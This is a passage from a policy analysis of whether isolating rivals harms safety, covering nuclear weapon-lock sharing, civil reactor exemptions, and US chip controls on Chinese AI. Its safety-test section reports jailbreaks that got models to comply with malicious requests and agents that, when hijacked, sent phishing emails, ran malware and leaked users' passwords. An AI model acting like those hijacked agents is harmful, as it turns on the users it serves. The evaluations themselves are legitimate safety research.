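The level of fear matches the last column better than the number of weapons does. The superpowers took large risks when neither had fewer weapons than its main rival, and China took smaller ones when it was far behind. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and fear is easier to identify after seeing what a government did. But these cases count against the claim that a state becomes reckless simply because it is behind.

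The risk from an AI coalition's lead therefore depends on what the lead would let it do to its rival. Chinese leaders might tolerate American models that are a year ahead at writing software. They would have more reason for alarm if American AI could find their mobile missiles and submarines by analyzing huge amounts of sensor data, a danger that Lieber and Press discussed in later work on improved targeting. Even if no one in Beijing believed in superintelligence, China might respond by loosening control of its nuclear weapons or by letting automated systems react to cyberattacks without waiting for a person.

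### Locks for a rival's weapons

Isolation could also make weapons less safe by keeping a state from learning what others know about preventing accidents. The best-known case of a leading nuclear state sharing such knowledge involves the permissive action link, a lock that Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe. The lock keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, and it allows only a few attempts. Modern versions are built deep inside the warhead, but even these can only delay a thief who has enough time and skill.

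The United States told the Soviet Union how the locks on American nuclear weapons worked in principle, and a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech in December 1962. The United States gave up no real advantage by sharing this, and it would be safer if no Soviet officer could fire a missile on his own.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines why sharing weapon safety technology succeeds in some cases and not in others. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s to later ones involving Russia, China and Pakistan, and finds that the technology itself makes a large difference. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites his work for the point that early weapon locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A Soviet engineer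 who heard the idea could design a version for Soviet warheads.

Later safety systems were harder to share. Engineers need to know a warhead's design to fit it with a modern lock, and neither side wants to show the other its designs. They also need tacit knowledge, such as how to test a part without damaging it and which faults to expect, and sharing that knowledge requires close contact and some trust.

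The other cases show how much depended on such contact:

- **Russia in the 1990s.** American and Russian weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992. Their scientists worked together for years on guarding and counting nuclear material, and American money paid for safer transport of warheads. The Soviet collapse had made Russia willing to let foreigners near some of its most secret sites.
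- **China in the 1990s.** The two countries' laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material, but Washington did not share its advanced locks. The exchanges ended around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.
- **Pakistan after 2001.** The United States secretly spent close to $100 million on training, fences, detectors and other equipment for Pakistan's nuclear sites. It withheld the locks, partly because its lawyers thought that non-proliferation rules forbade such help. Pakistani officers for their part suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch, and developed their own codes.

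Any leading state that offers safety technology to a state it is also trying to hold back faces the problem of suspicion like Pakistan's, because the recipient cannot easily tell whether the offer is meant to help or harm it. Legal rules meant to deny a state nuclear weapons also hindered efforts to make its existing ones safer.

Nobody can count the accidents that sharing prevented. The Soviet government had its own reasons to control its officers tightly and might have built locks without an American hint. A lock could also encourage a government to keep more weapons assembled because it now considers them safe. Laggards in the model by Stafford and colleagues sometimes respond similarly to better safety, by taking bigger risks. The case for sharing is strongest where a state would disperse its weapons in a crisis anyway, as Pakistan seems to plan to do.

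American and Chinese experts have since lost much of the contact on which this kind of sharing depends. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls China as a latecomer "eager to learn" when the two countries resumed scientific work in the 1970s. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese agencies between 2014 and 2020 on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

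Washington and Beijing share responsibility for the loss of dialogue. According to the Department of Defense, China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation in April 2024, and cites American policy on Taiwan as one reason for refusing to discuss how to prevent an accidental nuclear war. A state can isolate itself, and it can decline safety help when others offer it.

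### Safety exceptions in civil nuclear power

Nuclear suppliers have also had to decide whether to help make reactors safer in countries they were trying to deny nuclear technology. Suppliers faced this choice for decades at India's Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai. An American company built its two reactors, and in 1963 the United States agreed to supply their fuel for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law that barred such exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. India refused, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The Reagan administration was still prepared to help with spare parts in 1983, amid worries about radiation doses to the station's workers.

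In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar inspection rule for all its members. The rule exempted exports essential to the safe operation of existing plants, if those particular plants were open to inspectors. In 2001 Russia used this exemption to send fuel to Tarapur, which was open to inspectors. The United States and most other members objected that the sale broke the group's rules, but Russia invoked safety again for another delivery in 2006.

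The dispute was over what counts as safety. A new cooling pump or a better alarm clearly makes a reactor safer. Fresh fuel mainly keeps it running, and an operator that runs out can shut the reactor down. India could reply that an ageing plant needs steady operation and income to stay in good repair. A supplier that wants the sale will tend to accept the broader definition. AI chips would raise the same problem, since they can be used for both testing and training.

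Sharing safety information is less likely than supplying fuel to add to a state's weapons capability. American and Indian nuclear regulators began exchanging safety information in the 1990s. The United States suspended the exchange after India's 1998 nuclear tests and resumed it in 2003, so for about five years India went without a form of help that had given it no weapons.

The Soviet nuclear power industry shows how isolation can harm safety, including isolation between operators in the same country. In 1975, fuel melted in a reactor near Leningrad of the same type as those later built at Chernobyl. The authorities kept the details secret even from operators of similar reactors, who could have learned how the design behaved at low power. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, while CoCom was still in force, nuclear operators from East and West founded an association to inspect one another's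 plants and share accident reports.

China's civil reactors are more encouraging. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funded his research, that China had "achieved a remarkable safety record" in nuclear power and civil aviation. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that officials put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators could not keep up, a danger that might take years to show in the record. China entered both industries behind the West, but it bought foreign designs and worked with foreign companies. Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* describes the Haiyang plant in Shandong, where American reactors stand beside Chinese versions of them. If the record is as good as Ding thinks, it shows that a latecomer with access to the leaders' experience can be careful, but not how careful China would have been without that access.

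### What rivals could share about AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues ask which technical work on AI safety the United States and China could do together with little danger to either. They consider whether joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Safety and capability are often hard to separate. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful.

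| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | checking how much computing power a developer used | inspectors might learn other secrets |
| Protocols | a common definition of an AI incident | states might shape standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | a shared computing cluster for safety research | a rival could use it to build stronger AI |
| Evaluations | tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | the tests could reveal secrets or ways to improve models |

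Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas. A verification method can confirm what a developer has already declared without teaching the rival how to build anything. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory using only sensors with an agreed resolution. The two sides could develop the software in public and pay outsiders to find back doors. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little.

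Shared computers are riskier because they can serve almost any purpose. The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. A joint test for false or biased answers would reveal little, but researchers who test for dangerous abilities try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques can help a rival do the same. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks.

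These are informed judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety. The nuclear cases suggest that the safest things to share may not be the most useful. A protocol can be shared as a document, like the idea of the early locks, but the skill of noticing that a model is deceiving its testers may be closer to the tacit know-how that American and Russian scientists could exchange only after years of visits.

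RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws both lessons from the history of the locks. It recommends starting with risk management and incident reporting, which are less likely than technical cooperation to strengthen Chinese AI. It also recommends early contact between experts because later cooperation may depend on it. The incident channel Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 fits this advice. The exchange of testing methods Bessent described in November is more ambitious, and how much it reveals will depend on which tests the two governments choose.

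## Chinese AI under US chip controls since 2022

The United States has been trying to hold back Chinese AI since October 2022, and this is the only observable case of a deliberately maintained gap in AI. Since then, Chinese companies have had fewer and worse chips than their American competitors, though always more than Washington intended. Their models have stayed a few months behind, and most have done worse in safety tests. The controls plainly caused at least part of the chip shortage, but it is much less clear that they also made Chinese developers less careful.

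### Four years of controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It defined the restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, that it could still sell. New rules in October 2023 stopped those sales. They also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Since November 2023, Chinese-owned companies have needed a licence wherever they operate, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*.

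The United States then tightened some controls and loosened others. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run at full speed. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The administration had stopped Nvidia from selling China a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025, but it relented in July. From 15 January 2026 it reviewed applications to sell China the much more powerful H200 on a case-by-case basis, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

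All these rules governed where chips went, not who used them over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

In November the Commerce Department closed the remote-access loophole by regulation. Its export-control bureau said the new rule would stop "remote computing arrangements" from circumventing the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".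 That is roughly 760 H200s. By comparison, DeepSeek, which is known for its thrift, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule counts linked data centres together. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

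### How far behind China is

The gap is widest in compute. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Anthropic quotes an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. For example, it would rise by half if Nvidia's tripled between 2026 and 2027.

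The gap in what the models can do is much smaller. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

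*Open-weight models*, a list of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives lags of three to seven months depending on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index to estimate where GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, stands in computer security. The British AI Security Institute tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

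| What the estimate covers | Period in 2026 | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tests, best open-weight model | December | 3 | Raschka |
| General tests, leading open-weight models | January to May | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General tests, GLM-5.2 | June | 6 | CAISI |
| Judging photographs of furniture assembly | September | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Computer security, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | April to June | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
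| Computer security, GLM-5.3 | October | 6 to 7 | Barry |

The choice of test explains some of the spread in estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions can also enter their training data by accident. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public set of school mathematics problems, about the same as the American models. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another language, it scored 41.7%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

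The gap is also wider on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow security exercises but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack. Small differences in reliability compound with each step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes all 32 in about 72% of attempts, while one that gets each right 95% of the time finishes in about 19%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

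None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the two countries, because companies in both have unreleased models and not all open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's method, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon faces no chip restrictions.

The gap in performance is also oddly small given the large gap in compute. If American research had been 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research since October 2022, as Parrack's estimate implies, and neither country had copied the other, Chinese laboratories would have made about 25 months of progress in 48 and would now be almost two years behind. Parrack's figure describes today's conditions, when AI does more of the research, so it probably exaggerates the effect in earlier years. But Chinese companies must also have found ways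 to make up for the chips they could not buy.

### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese companies

Chinese executives have said for years that limited access to chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, described the effect of supplying American chips to China as "huge, really huge".

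These executives have an interest in blaming a shortage of chips, since it is a respectable excuse for being behind. But Chinese officials and state media have a motive to call the controls useless, and the executives contradict them in public at some risk.

In November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the usual interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models at launch. If each new Moonshot model started with the same lag, a six-month interval would let the lag grow to eight months before the next release, with an average of five. With a one-year interval, the average would be eight months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models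 may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible lag of up to nine months.

Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source told The Business Times that American companies' defences against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both the US government's restrictions on chips and American AI companies' restrictions on access to their models.

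The sources for these delays are anonymous, and the delay for Moonshot is a forecast of what would follow a complete loss of access, which has not happened. If the forecasts are right, they also suggest that the earlier controls did less than their supporters hoped, because Moonshot could keep to a six-month schedule as long as it could rent chips abroad.

### Chips, efficiency and copying

Chinese companies have coped with the shortage in several ways, and the controls can take only part of the credit or blame for each.

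**Domestic chips.** China wanted its own chips long before the US controls. It founded its main fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced the Made in China 2025 plan a year later. The controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips. Progress has been slow on the hardest technology. China still cannot get the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Even so, the executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the worry that importing American chips would delay China's self-sufficiency.

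**Efficiency.** According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the price. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 and built on a base of 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. In UK AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models from the previous winter and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. However, CAISI found in 2025 that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. Prices are also an imperfect guide to efficiency because a company can sell at a loss.

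Scarcity probably pushed Chinese engineers towards these methods, but every AI company wants to spend less on computing. Anthropic argues that efficient methods multiply the value of chips and do not replace them. A laboratory that doubles what it can do with each chip gains little on a rival that has nine times as many chips and can adopt the same method from its published paper.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a company skip much of the research behind a model. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, published by The Decoder, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to the article, Kimi K3's uneven results give the charge some support. American companies block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would learn less about hacking than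 about other subjects. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a model might also be weak at hacking because its developer never tried to teach it that skill. The delay to GLM-5.5 is better evidence that distillation mattered, because blocking distillation appears to have slowed the model's release.

Some companies evaded the controls by obtaining restricted chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting the chips was easier and, until November 2026, often legal.

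China was therefore only partly excluded for four years. That makes the period a poor guide to what complete exclusion would do.

### How Chinese models do in safety tests

CAISI published its first large comparison in September 2025, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's refusals. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated workplace, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

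The comparison was part of President Trump's action plan, and the commerce secretary announced it by saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. UK AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused requests but complied when testers asked again.

Later results are more mixed. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks that the British and American testers set. GLM-5.2 was more robust than the other Chinese models. None of the publicly known attacks hijacked it, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking even under a jailbreak. But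 when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in writing attack software, without stating a harmful purpose, it refused none of them. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, refusing none of the hacking or biology tasks. The two sets of results need not conflict, since CAISI's show that the model reacts more to obvious malice than to the danger of the task.

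CAISI's method favours the American side in one respect. American companies put separate filters around their models that can block a dangerous request before the model answers it. CAISI left these on when it tested safeguards, as they would be for the public, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own computers, without such filters. This comparison is right for judging what a criminal can use today, but it is a less reliable guide to how much care each developer took.

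Chinese companies also publish less about safety testing. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Z.ai reported GLM-5.2's coding scores but, as CAISI notes, none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A laboratory can test a model without publishing the results, so the count is a better measure of how open laboratories are than of how careful they are about safety.

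Releasing a model's weights adds a further danger because, once others have downloaded them, the company can no longer watch how people use the model, ban the worst users or repair weaknesses, as it could with a closed model. In October 2026 Epoch AI researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

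### China's own rules and standards

Chinese law requires AI companies to test their models, mainly for speech the government objects to. Under the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95%. Political content comes first on the standard's list of risks. The Interim Measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

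The government has paid more attention to catastrophic risks since then, mostly without imposing requirements. A national safety framework issued in September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse for weapons. China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, promising better monitoring and evaluation of risks. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that the article creates no new duties for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the country's main cybersecurity standards committee has set up a working group on AI safety. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, extended its safety tests to cover the risks of the most advanced models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT now invites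 companies to register for assessments.

Chinese evaluators sometimes criticize Chinese companies' models. A state-affiliated think tank concluded that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also discussed loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. American laboratories give that risk much more weight, which could explain some of the difference between American and Chinese testing.

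Voluntary safety commitments have a weak record. Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, found surprising agreement on safety between leading Chinese and American developers. Some Chinese companies had signed the commitments that governments and AI companies drew up in Seoul in May 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* later found that none of these companies had fulfilled them, though it described compliance as patchy everywhere. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments within China. The strongest Chinese effort came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI on a detailed framework for managing the risks of advanced models and published test results alongside it.

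Concordia AI also runs a monitoring service that applies the same tests to models from 15 Chinese and Western developers. The service covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarises the service's report for the first quarter of 2026, which found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

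The 2024 standard suggests that a lack of chips does not prevent Chinese companies from training models to refuse requests. The companies train models to refuse political questions because the law requires it, and training a model to refuse requests for help making a weapon takes no more computing power than training it to refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square killings. Jailbreaks make this harder, but GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese company can make progress against them too.

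### Before and after 2022

Testing whether exclusion made Chinese developers careless requires comparing their safety practices before and after the first chip controls, but there is almost no comparable evidence from before. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls began, and systematic tests for dangerous abilities were rare in any country until the following year.

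After the controls began, safety work seems to have developed similarly in the US and China. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that tied a company's safety measures to its models' abilities. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, released its first safety test the same month, and CAICT followed in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. Chinese work on safety therefore began and expanded under the controls. It might have expanded faster without them, but the dates show no decline.

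Open-weight release in China also predates the controls. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, released the weights of its GLM-130B model in August 2022. The controls may still have encouraged the practice. A company with too few chips to serve customers around the world can release its model for others to run, gaining users and reputation while using little of its own computing power. If so, exclusion made Chinese AI less safe through commercial incentives, not fear or resentment. But Meta also released the weights of its Llama models while buying enormous numbers of chips, so a chip shortage is not the only reason to do it.

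### Companies that are behind but can buy chips

Some Western companies also trail the leaders in managing risks, though no government denies them chips. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade companies on how they manage risks, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the other five companies it assessed. Three of those five were Chinese. The other two, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, received grades about as low as the Chinese companies'. The same three companies still led in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

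xAI and the French company Mistral both had free access to Nvidia's best products. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. Mistral released the weights of its first model in September 2023 with a note that the model had no moderation mechanisms. If a Chinese company had done either of these things, people would suspect that the chip controls had contributed.

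The comparison suggests that resentment and distrust are minor causes, but exclusion may still contribute in another way. Chip controls work by keeping a company behind, and being behind may itself lead to less testing. Meta and xAI could then be evidence of the danger, since they show what happens when companies are behind for any reason. Comparing Chinese companies only with others that are behind leaves out any harm that exclusion does by keeping them behind.

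Other explanations fit the grades equally well. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had founders who worried about advanced AI from the start, and they hired people to work on safety years before they led the industry. Money is another possible explanation, since Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, too little to pay for a large safety department.

Releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards removable, but does not force a developer to release it with weak ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in CAISI's first comparison, provides some evidence of this. If it was among the models behind the 8% figure and CAISI weighted them equally, it complied with at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused them all, which is far below DeepSeek's 94%.

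Chinese companies also differ considerably on safety, although the same chip rules apply to them all. Washington added Z.ai to its trade blacklist in January 2025, putting it in a worse position than most competitors. Yet Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, and its GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. On this evidence, a company's own priorities affect its safeguards more than how severely Washington treats it.

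Chinese laboratories do have weaker safety practices, but there are several likely causes, and nobody has shown that exclusion is an important one. Critics of the controls therefore cannot use the test results as proof that denying China chips makes its developers reckless. Advocates who cite the same results as a reason to keep China behind also have no evidence that doing so has made its developers more careful.

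### Data that would separate the causes

An evaluator could remove some of the confusion by running open-weight models from China, the United States and Europe on the same computers, without outer filters, and repeating the tests for each new release. It could then compare models of equal ability, such as a Chinese model from December 2026 and an American one from three months earlier. Concordia AI's monitoring comes closest because it covers both Chinese and American developers and repeats its tests every quarter.

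Researchers cannot tell from public tests how much a company gives up for safety. They would need to know what share of its compute and staff it devotes to safety, how many days it tests a finished model before release, and whether it has ever delayed a model because of the results. Companies treat most of this as confidential.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers the best chance so far to measure the effect of exclusion itself, because it came into force on a known date and affects companies that rent chips abroad much more than those that train mainly at home. Suppose that before the rule both groups tested each new model for 30 days, and that a year later the companies that rented abroad test for 20 days and the others for 27. Industry-wide changes would then explain about three days of the ten-day drop among companies that rented abroad, and the rule would explain the other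 seven. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That may not hold if the American campaign against distillation, which has tightened at the same time, hurts one group more than the other.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as less care. A company short of chips may release fewer models and spend longer on each, as Moonshot expects to do. It could use the extra months for testing or for improving performance. Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain their licences, so the first models fully affected by the rule will probably appear later that year.
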